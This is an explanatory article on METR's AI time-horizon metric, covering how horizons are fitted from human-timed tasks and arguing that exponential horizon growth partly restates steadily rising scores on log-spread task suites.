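# AI time horizons and benchmark scores: is exponential horizon growth a restatement of rising scores?

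## What a time horizon is and how it is computed from test results

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a competent programmer an hour; it does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) called the plot the most famous chart in AI in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

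A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time the agent can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new measurements, explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them in parallel.

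### Timing the humans

METR gets the hours by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half.) Human times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that they tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts the models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

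This average excludes failed attempts, which were common: in the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR leaves out the failures because many had little to do with difficulty. Some people lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme gave people a motive to guess quickly or to quit early and move on to an easier task. But if only fast or lucky people finish a task, its recorded length is too short, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this is probably worst for the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the failures and got horizons 28–47% higher. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis, as expected, because lengthening all the tasks by a similar factor raises all the horizons together.

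For some tasks METR has no successful timed attempt, so a researcher estimates the length instead. METR estimated in a March 2026 note that about 80% of times from a single human attempt fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

The measured length of a task also depends heavily on who is timed. When METR gave outside contractors some issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project before.

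### The tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with a larger one, version 1.1, which has 228. They come from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | about 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | about a minute to at most 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between formats, given examples (56 minutes) |
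| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours each | Write a fast routine for a graphics processor |

Human participants in RE-Bench were told to score as high as they could in a fixed eight hours, rather than being timed until they finished. Every task therefore has a length of eight hours. An AI agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours.

The suite has few long tasks. Version 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR has human times for only five of them, and the times for the rest are estimates.

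Much of the later argument depends on how task lengths are distributed. A suite is *log-uniform* if each doubling of task length contains the same number of tasks. For example, it would have as many tasks between 15 and 30 minutes long as between one and two hours. METR's suite ranges from about a second to more than a day of work, but it is only loosely log-uniform. In the original version, most SWAA tasks took between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks took more than four minutes, with few tasks in between.

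A suite reaches *saturation* when models solve nearly all of it, so that scores can hardly rise further. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described version 1.1 as "now nearly saturated", and it warns on its measurements page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

### A curve for each model

METR tests a model inside a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop until it submits an answer. Together, the model and scaffold form the *agent*. The agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's current description) and passes or fails each time. Its *raw score* is the share of the task suite it completes.

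METR then fits a success curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

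A little algebra makes this easier to picture. The formula is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

so the agent's odds of success depend only on the *ratio* between its horizon and the length of the task. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. If β is 2, it cuts them to a quarter. And the formula treats the step from one minute to two in exactly the same way as the step from five hours to ten. That is an assumption, and a pretty strong one.

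Now take an invented model that makes eight attempts at each of four tasks:

| Task length | Passes out of 8 | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 2 | 20% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 2% |

The fitted h and β are the values that make this pattern of passes and failures most probable (the "maximum likelihood" values). The model fails as often at 64 minutes as it passes at 16, and as often at 256 as it passes at 4. Because of this symmetry, the curve crosses one half midway between 16 and 64 on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon is 32 minutes. The best-fitting slope is about 2, using natural logarithms.

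The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to four fifths gives h × (1/4)^(1/β), here about 16 minutes.

Suppose a second invented model passes 7, 5, 3 and 1 times on the same four tasks. It has the same raw score as the first, 16 passes out of 32, and the same 50% horizon. But it passes easy tasks less often and hard tasks more often, so its curve is flatter. The slope drops to about 0.9 and the 80% horizon to about 7 minutes. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

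METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate the result. To compute error bars, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve to each sample. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR now regards as a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

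The same curve is used in *item-response theory*, the statistics that examiners use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, whereas an examiner would infer difficulty from who got the question right. A task that takes humans ten minutes therefore counts as a ten-minute task even if every model fails it.

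The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes passed and sometimes failed on the rest.

### A line through the horizons

METR fits each model's curve separately, using only that model's results. The calculation so far does not use release dates, so shuffling them would not change any model's horizon.

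METR uses release dates in a second calculation. It takes the models that were at the frontier when they were released, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In the original paper, the models ranged from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

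With version 1.1, METR re-estimated 14 models. Some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The doubling time in this January 2026 release depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. It was 196 days starting from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023.

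The doubling time also depends on the task list. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR attributes the change to lower horizon estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, as shown in the table. Most of these shifts came from the new mix of tasks and random noise between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore "reflect a slightly different underlying trend".

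Horizons kept rising through 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours"; The Decoder reported an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's next update. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days).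 This is between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

### What the dispute is about

In December 2025, shash42, a user of the online forum LessWrong, published *How to game the METR plot*. Among other complaints, the post suggested that the horizon "might be adding little information beyond benchmark accuracy", since shash42 could recover the exponential trend from total scores alone. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, defended the choice of curve but agreed with much of the diagnosis, saying that the exponential appears because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter showed that small differences in score can become large differences in horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5 had about double the horizon of GPT-5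 and triple that of o3.

Three different questions get tangled up in this argument.

The two invented models above had equal scores and equal 50% horizons but quite different 80% horizons. So whether someone can work out a model's horizon from its raw score and the task lengths, without seeing which tasks it passed, may depend on which horizon they want.

METR's method does not force the trend to be exponential. Even if each model's horizon were a fixed function of its score, the trend across models would depend on how scores changed over time. If scores stalled for two years, the trend line would go flat.

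A time horizon in hours and a percentage score can carry the same information about a set of test results, but only the horizon refers to something outside the test, which is how long the tasks take people. How well human time works as a scale depends partly on whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI by a matching amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that this relationship is close to a straight line over most of the range, but that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

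## Why steady score gains on log-spread tasks give exponential horizon growth

A benchmark could have ten tasks that take a skilled human 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and so on up to 512. If a model solves every task up to some time horizon and fails everything longer, each extra task it solves adds ten points to its score and doubles its horizon. A model that solves five tasks scores 50% and has a horizon of 16 minutes, while one that solves six scores 60% and has a horizon of 32 minutes. If each year's best model solves one more task than the last, the score rises linearly and the horizon grows exponentially.

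The doubling comes from the spacing of the tasks. If the ten tasks instead took 50, 100, 150 minutes, and so on up to 500, solving one more would add 50 minutes to the horizon, and a steady rise in the score would make the horizon grow linearly.

The spacing of task lengths changes how scores rise but not how the models' limits grow, so a benchmark designer can't use it to choose which kind of growth to find. Take four models whose limits double from 64 minutes to 128, 256 and 512. On the doubling benchmark their scores rise steadily, from 70% to 80%, 90% and 100%. On the evenly spaced one, the same models score 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

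Real models have no sharp limit, so the rest of the argument uses METR's success curve to test how much of the simple result still holds. The worked numbers come from arithmetic on an idealised suite, not from METR's published results.

### The score that goes with each horizon

The idealised suite has exactly log-uniform task lengths from 1 second to 30 hours, roughly the range of METR's real suite. With times in seconds, let a and b be the natural logarithms of the shortest and longest task lengths, and let x be the natural logarithm of a model's 50% time horizon, h. Then a = 0 and b = 11.6, so the width of the suite is L = b − a = 11.6.

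The expected score S is the model's average chance of success over all the tasks. Because the lengths are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, this average is the area under the success curve between a and b, divided by L. Integrating the logistic curve gives

S = [ln(1 + e^(β(x − a))) − ln(1 + e^(β(x − b)))] / (βL)

The formula looks worse than it is. The function ln(1 + e^y) is close to y when y is well above zero, and close to zero when y is well below it. If the horizon is much longer than the shortest task and much shorter than the longest, the first logarithm is therefore about β(x − a) and the second is about zero. The slope β cancels, leaving

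S ≈ (x − a) / L

So the score is simply how far along the logarithmic scale the horizon has got. Turning this around gives x ≈ a + LS, or, without the logarithms,

h ≈ shortest length × (longest length / shortest length)^S

In the idealised suite, the longest task is 108,000 times as long as the shortest, so the horizon h is about 108,000^S seconds, where S is the score. A score of 50% gives a horizon of about 5.5 minutes, and 70% gives about 56 minutes. Because the score is in the exponent, h grows exponentially when the score rises steadily.

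METR's fitting procedure ties the curve directly to the score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the likelihood that the procedure maximises. At the maximum, no small change in h improves the fit, which implies that the METR-weighted gaps between a model's actual and predicted success rates sum to zero across the tasks. The fitted curve therefore always predicts exactly the weighted total score that the model got.

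The score alone doesn't quite determine the horizon, because curves with different slopes can predict the same total. The derivation also needs an assumption about the slope β, and the simplest is that all models share one value. Each score then corresponds to exactly one horizon, regardless of which tasks the model passed. Fithian reproduces METR's chart with a single shared slope. METR also tested this assumption by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curves, and predicting the results on the missing family. Of the curve types it tried, the logistic with one shared slope predicted best on both error measures, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

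The value of β has little effect on the score when the horizon is well within the suite's range of task lengths. With a one-hour horizon, the full formula gives a score of 68% if β is 0.5 and 70% if β is 1.

METR's models fall in about this range. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original suite is roughly 0.6, apparently measured per doubling of task length, which would be about 0.87 with natural logarithms. Claude Opus 4.6 had a flatter curve. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon only a little over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6 in natural logarithms. A value of 0.7 is a fair middle choice, and gives these scores:

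| 50% horizon | Score by the straight line | Score by the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 6% | 12% |
| 1 minute | 35% | 36% |
| 5.5 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 95% | 88% |
| 30 hours | 100% | 91% |

For horizons from one minute to one hour, the straight line is accurate to within about a point. It fails at the ends because the suite runs out of tasks on one side of the model's horizon. A model with a 30-hour horizon still fails half of the 30-hour tasks and many of the 10-hour ones, but the suite has no 60-hour tasks where lucky passes could offset those failures.

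Wright and Douglas derived the formula in *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing*, a 1975 University of Chicago memorandum, for exams whose questions increase in difficulty by equal steps. They wanted pupils to be able to choose their own section of a graded booklet, count their correct answers, and look up their ability in a printed table without a computer. Their ability scale corresponds to βx, and their "test width" to βL.

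They also checked a shortcut in the derivation, which treats a finite set of questions as a continuous spread, and found the resulting approximations "exceptionally accurate". METR's 228 tasks are plenty by that standard, though their spacing is less regular than in a designed exam. A log-uniform suite of that size would have about 14 tasks in each doubling, and about 26 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 31 in that range.

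### Six points of score per doubling

Going from one second to thirty hours takes about 16.7 doublings. If the whole range is worth 100 points, each doubling of the horizon is worth 100 / 16.7, or about 6 points.

The full formula gives almost the same figure in the middle of the suite. The rate at which the score rises with x is

[chance of passing the shortest task − chance of passing the longest task] / L

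If a model always passed the shortest tasks and always failed the longest, the top line would be 1 and each doubling would be worth exactly the 6 points. At the midpoint of the idealised suite, with β at 0.7, the chances are about 98% and 2%. This reduces the gain to 5.8 points. (The correction factor is tanh(βL/4), which *Computerizing Woodcock's Test Construction Nomograph*, a note on exam design, uses to work out the precision of evenly spaced tests.)

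METR's real results are close to this. o3 scored 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, and their horizons on the original suite were 94 and 289 minutes, a gain of about 5.6 points per doubling of the horizon.

Doubling the horizon raises the score so little because it barely changes the model's results on most of the suite. A model whose horizon goes from 5 minutes to 10 already passed nearly all the tasks that take a few seconds, and it still fails nearly all the tasks that take a day. Only the tasks within a few doublings of the horizon can add much to its score. If every task took exactly 5 minutes, the same improvement would raise the score from 50% to about 62%, twice the gain on the log-spread suite. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, made the general point that a test with questions of varied difficulty separates people of nearly equal ability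 less well than a test pitched at their level.

But a suite of only 5-minute tasks would be useless for comparing GPT-2 with Claude Opus 4.5, because GPT-2 would fail almost all of them and Opus 4.5 would pass almost all of them. Wright and Douglas compared a test with questions bunched in the middle to a yardstick with its marks bunched in the middle, and preferred even spacing when an examiner doesn't know where on the scale the test-takers will fall. METR was in a similar position because it had to put models with horizons of seconds and of hours on one chart.

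A drawback of log-spread tasks is that small changes in score correspond to large changes in the horizon. Solving one more task out of 228 adds 0.44 points to the score and raises the horizon by about 5% in the middle of the idealised suite. A five-point gain is most of a doubling there, and more than a doubling near the top.

### Reading the horizon off a ranked list

The straight-line formula suggests a way to estimate a horizon without fitting a curve. The tasks are sorted from shortest to longest, and the horizon is the length of the task whose percentile in that list matches the model's score. For example, a model that scores 60% on 200 tasks would get the length of the 120th task as its horizon.

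If a model has a sharp limit, its score is exactly the share of tasks shorter than that limit. If its chance of success instead follows a logistic curve, its score is nearly the share of tasks shorter than its horizon, because the curve is symmetric about its halfway point. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 has a 62% chance of passing a 30-minute task and a 38% chance of passing a two-hour task. Given 100 tasks of each length, it passes on average 62 of the short ones and 38 of the long ones. The total is 100, the same as if it passed every 30-minute task and failed every two-hour one.

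The same thing happens at every distance from the horizon. With a one-hour horizon, a 15-minute task pairs with a four-hour task, and a 6-minute task with a ten-hour one. A log-uniform suite has equally many tasks on both sides of each pair, so the errors cancel unless one side falls outside the suite. This happens for tasks shorter than 2 minutes, because their partners would be longer than the suite's 30-hour maximum. The model fails a few of these short tasks, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours on which successes could offset those failures.

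These leftover failures make the look-up come out slightly low in the upper half of the suite. Solving the score formula for the horizon shows by how much:

x = a + LS + (1/β) × ln[(1 − e^(−βLS)) / (1 − e^(−βL(1 − S)))]

This is Wright and Douglas's inverse formula, written in the symbols for time horizons. The first two terms are the look-up, and the last term corrects for the ends and is zero when the score is 50%. In the idealised suite, the look-up gives 14.5 minutes for a model with a true horizon of 15 minutes, and 53 minutes for one with a true horizon of an hour. The error is larger at four hours, where the look-up gives just under three hours.

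METR has used the inverse calculation for benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage. It assumes a slope, uses the human times of the tasks to predict the average score at a trial horizon, and adjusts the horizon until the predicted score matches the real one. Only one horizon fits, because a longer horizon always raises the predicted score. The tasks don't need to be log-uniform, since the method uses their actual lengths. Log-uniformity makes the score rise with log horizon in a straight line rather than along some other curve.

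The straight line also holds for success curves that aren't logistic. Suppose every model's success curve has the same shape, and a better model's curve is shifted to the right on the logarithmic scale. As long as the model passes nearly all the shortest tasks and fails nearly all the longest, doubling its horizon adds as many successes as there are tasks in one doubling of task length, which is again a gain of about 6 points.

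If the curve is lopsided, the unexpected passes and failures don't cancel, but they leave the same proportional error for every model. For example, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has noted that tasks made of a growing number of steps, all of which have to go right, suggest an exponential success curve instead of a logistic one. A model with an exponential curve has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human work, and the look-up gives about 81% of its true 50% horizon, whether that horizon is ten minutes or two hours. Multiplying every horizon by 0.81 lowers the trend line without changing the doubling time.

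The same reasoning applies to the 80% horizon. With one shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon (about a seventh when β is 0.7), so both must double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found close to this.

### Adding the calendar

Suppose frontier scores rise by a constant amount g each year. Since x ≈ a + LS, the logarithm of the horizon rises by Lg each year. The horizon is therefore multiplied by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

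At 6 points per doubling, METR's original doubling time of 207 days, or about 1.76 doublings a year, corresponds to a gain of 10 or 11 points a year on a log-uniform suite. METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 corresponds to about 17 points a year, and its 89 days for models since 2024 corresponds to about 25. These gains are large but not strange for an AI benchmark, and a plot of the scores alone would show a line rising at a moderate slope.

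The translation also works for other kinds of growth. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR's study compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends, and the exponential fitted substantially better than the other two. On a log-uniform suite, linear growth in the horizon would appear as scores that rise more and more slowly, because each doubling takes twice as long as the last but still adds only 6 points. Hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a definite date, would appear as scores that rise faster and faster. Much of METR's finding from this comparison could therefore be restated, without mentioning hours, as scores rising at a fairly even pace.

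Scores can't keep rising at an even pace, though, because they stop at 100%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* notes that METR's study made this very objection to accuracy as a measure of growth. A more realistic assumption is that scores follow an S-shaped curve over time, which is what Epoch AI, a research institute, and others have found on many benchmarks, as METR points out. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

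S = 1 / (1 + e^(−kτ))

Here τ is the time in years since the score passed 50%, and k is the rate. The odds of success, S / (1 − S), grow by a factor of e^k each year. This logistic curve is separate from the one that relates success to task length.

In the middle of the S-curve, the score rises by k/4 a year. Since the log horizon rises by L for each full unit of score, it grows at about

Lk/4 per year

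Near the top, the score hardly moves, but the horizon goes on growing. To see why, look at the failures. When a logistic curve in time is close to 100%, the share of failures shrinks by a constant proportion each year, a factor of e^(−k). On the horizon side, once the horizon is well past the longest task, doubling it divides the remaining failures by about 2^β. More generally, the failures shrink in proportion to h^(−β). For both statements to hold, h has to grow by a factor of e^(k/β) each year, so the log horizon grows at about

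k/β per year

Growth is exponential in each region because its rate there is constant. With β at 0.7 and L at 11.6, the rate falls by roughly half, from about 2.9k in the middle region to about 1.4k in the late region.

The two expressions are equal when βL = 4, about half the width of the idealised suite (where βL is 8.1). But the straight-line approximation behind Lk/4 is no longer good for a suite that narrow, and the full formula puts late growth about a quarter below middle growth. The full formula makes late growth slower than middle growth for a suite of any width, although the gap is small when the suite is very narrow.

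To put dates on this, take k to be 0.5 per year. The score then needs almost nine years to climb from 10% to 90%. Its horizon on the idealised suite would develop as follows:

| Score | Years since 50% | 50% horizon | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.5 minutes | 169 days |
| 70% | 1.7 | 1 hour | 189 days |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4 hours | 219 days |
| 90% | 4.4 | 22 hours | 270 days |
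| 95% | 5.9 | 81 hours | 307 days |

The doubling time continues to lengthen towards a limit of 354 days. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon curve would bend gently downwards, but someone with noisy data for only two or three of these years could easily fit a straight line to it. Meanwhile, the annual gain in score would fall from over 12 points to less than 3. Scores can therefore flatten while the horizon still grows exponentially, though more slowly than before.

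The pattern is symmetric, so the doubling time would shorten until the score reached 50% and lengthen afterwards. METR's data don't fit this well. The idealised suite reaches 50% at a horizon of 5.5 minutes, a little above GPT-4's. Later models score in the upper half of the range, where a single logistic curve in time implies slower horizon growth, yet the doubling time in METR's January 2026 figures shortened. An S-curve with one fixed rate can't produce that speed-up on evenly spaced tasks, so either scores began rising faster in 2024 and 2025 or the uneven spacing of the real tasks distorted the trend.

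Conversely, if the horizon doubles at a constant rate, x rises linearly over time, and the score formula converts x into a score. The score rises slowly while the horizon is shorter than the shortest task, and reaches about 9% when the two are equal. It then rises almost linearly, begins to level off as the horizon approaches the longest task, and is about 91% when the horizon equals that task's length. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would take about nine and a half years to grow from 1 second to 30 hours.

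If the horizon grows at a constant exponential rate, the score follows a ramp with rounded ends, which looks a lot like a logistic curve. When the two curves start from the same point at 50% with the same slope, their scores never differ by more than about 4 or 5 points on the idealised suite, but their horizons differ much more. After the horizon on the constant exponential has doubled eight more times, it is 23 hours and the score is 90%. On the same date, the logistic curve gives a score of 86% and a horizon of only 11 hours.

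## What the derivation leaves for the data to decide

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 claimed that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" once METR assumes a logistic curve, since any new model that solves one more task will continue the trend. Another commenter replied that whether the trend continues depends on when the model solves that task. One extra task raises the horizon by about the same factor whether the new model arrives after three months or three years, but the growth rates in the two cases are very different.

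### Three score histories

The formula that turns scores into horizons contains no dates, so it works equally well on any history of scores. Here are three invented ones, converted with the full formula for the idealised suite (log-uniform from 1 second to 30 hours, with a slope of 0.7):

| Year | Steady score | Horizon | Stalled score | Horizon | Accelerating score | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
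| 0 | 50% | 5.5 min | 50% | 5.5 min | 50% | 5.5 min |
| 1 | 55% | 10 min | 55% | 10 min | 52% | 7 min |
| 2 | 60% | 18 min | 60% | 18 min | 56% | 11 min |
| 3 | 65% | 34 min | 60% | 18 min | 62% | 23 min |
| 4 | 70% | 63 min | 60% | 18 min | 70% | 63 min |

When scores rise steadily, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 or 1.9 every year, which is nearly exponential. When scores stall, the horizon stops growing too. When scores accelerate, the yearly factor rises from 1.3 to 1.6, 2.1 and then 2.7, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially. All three histories use the same tasks and success curve.

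The table shows that a change in the pace of progress would have bent the trend, even if progress had never stopped. After seeing other people's fits, shash42 came to think that the logistic curve didn't matter much, and guessed that only months without progress would have broken the trend. Fithian calls the exponential growth "entirely empirical".

So why might the horizon grow exponentially? *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism. Suppose a task consists of n steps, all of which have to go right, and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε. Its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals one half when

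n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

A model with an error rate of 1% per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises this to 138 steps. Error rates typically fall as a power law in computing power, which has grown exponentially, so the error rate halves at regular intervals and the horizon doubles each time.

If this mechanism is right, the horizon grows exponentially regardless of how the benchmark's tasks are spaced, and scores rise steadily *because* the tasks are log-spread. But the mechanism assumes that human time is proportional to the number of steps, that errors are independent, and that a single error makes the task fail, whereas real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes.

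Progress can also speed up or slow down while computing power keeps growing at the same rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Outsiders can check only part of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions.

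An acceleration in such an index might also come partly from the benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that benchmark designers choose tasks that distinguish current models. He suggests this could explain why both the Epoch index and time horizons seemed to speed up in 2024.

### Changing the mix of tasks

Even if scores could have followed another path, METR's choice of tasks whose lengths are spread across a log scale might still seem to make the horizon exponential. One way to test this is to change the tasks while keeping the model the same.

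A model with a one-hour horizon scores 70% on the idealised suite. About 29% of the tasks are longer than an hour, and the model passes about a quarter of those. Removing half of these long tasks at random raises the score to 77%, because the model failed most of the tasks removed. But the model still passes about 27% of four-hour tasks, whether the suite contains forty of them or twenty. If the success curve is right, the fit will still give a one-hour horizon on average, though the estimate is noisier with fewer tasks.

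This follows from how the fit works. At the best values of h and β, two sums over the tasks are zero:

Σ w(S − p) = 0 and Σ w(S − p) log t = 0

Here S is the model's observed success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, t is the task's length and w is its weight. If the curve is right, S − p averages zero on every task at the true values of h and β. Both sums then average zero whatever the weights are, even if some tasks are removed, since removing a task is the same as setting its weight to zero.

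A conversion from score to horizon has no such protection, because it applies to only one mix of tasks. Putting the new score of 77% into the formula for the full suite would give a horizon of 2.7 hours.

A bigger change is to spread the tasks evenly in ordinary time, from 0 to 30 hours. The next table shows the scores models with various horizons would then get. The third column is for models that solve every task up to their horizon and none longer, and the last is for models with a slope of 0.7.

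| 50% horizon | Log-spread suite, slope 0.7 | Even suite, sharp limit | Even suite, slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 36% | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| 15 minutes | 58% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 3% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 13% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 88% | 53% | 55% |

From 15 minutes onwards, each row has four times the horizon of the row above. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate, these rows would be equally far apart in time. The log-spread suite would then show successive gains of 12, 10 and 8 points. With the same exponential growth, scores on the even suite with a sharp limit would stay near zero for years and then rise sharply, with gains of about 2.5, 10 and 40 points.

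If scores on the even suite rose steadily instead, a sharp limit would make the horizon grow linearly, by 1.5 hours for each 5-point gain. With a slope of 0.7, growth is not linear, because models pass some tasks far beyond their horizon. A 5-point gain then adds about 40 minutes to a one-hour horizon, 1 hour 40 minutes to a four-hour horizon, and 6 hours to a sixteen-hour one. The horizon grows by increasing amounts but by a shrinking percentage.

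Log spacing therefore makes scores rise in a straight line but can't make the horizon double. METR had a practical reason to choose it. If the 228 tasks were spread evenly over 30 hours, they would be about 8 minutes apart, so GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would be shorter than almost every task, and the horizons of earlier models would be little more than guesses.

### When the mix does affect the horizon

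This defence of the horizon assumes that longer tasks are reliably harder for AI. A commenter on shash42's post gave the counterexample of a pocket calculator, where the time a human needs is a poor guide to which multiplications the machine can do. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand takes 36 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying a ten-digit number by a two-digit one takes only 20. The calculator fails only when the answer is too long for it, and both answers fit on a twelve-digit display.

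The horizon is unstable when task length only weakly predicts success. If one model passes 50% of one-hour tasks and the next passes 55%, a slope of 0.7 raises the horizon from 60 minutes to 80. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement raises it to more than seven hours, because the success curve is so flat that a small upward shift moves the 50% point a long way. Fithian warns against treating such a jump as a large gain in capability, because the two models perform about equally well at every length in between. METR had this problem with tasks about understanding videos, where human time was a poor predictor of success.

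A narrow range of task lengths makes estimates of weaker models' horizons depend on the assumed slope. If every task takes between 30 minutes and two hours, these models' horizons are shorter than any task in the suite and have to be extrapolated. A model that passes 22% of 30-minute tasks has an estimated horizon of 2.4 minutes if the slope is 0.5, 5 minutes if it is 0.7, and 8.6 minutes if it is 1. A narrow range also makes it hard to tell exponential growth from linear growth, because the two look similar over one or two doublings.

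Even a wide suite can give a misleading horizon if success rates don't follow a logistic curve. Suppose a model passes 90% of its 4-minute and 16-minute tasks but only 10% of its 64-minute and 256-minute tasks. A logistic curve can't drop that abruptly and also stay level on both sides, so the fitted curve declines more gradually. With equal numbers of tasks at each length, the fitted horizon is 32 minutes. Removing half of the 64- and 256-minute tasks gives errors on the short tasks more weight in the fit and raises the horizon to 36 minutes, even though the model's success rate at each length hasn't changed.

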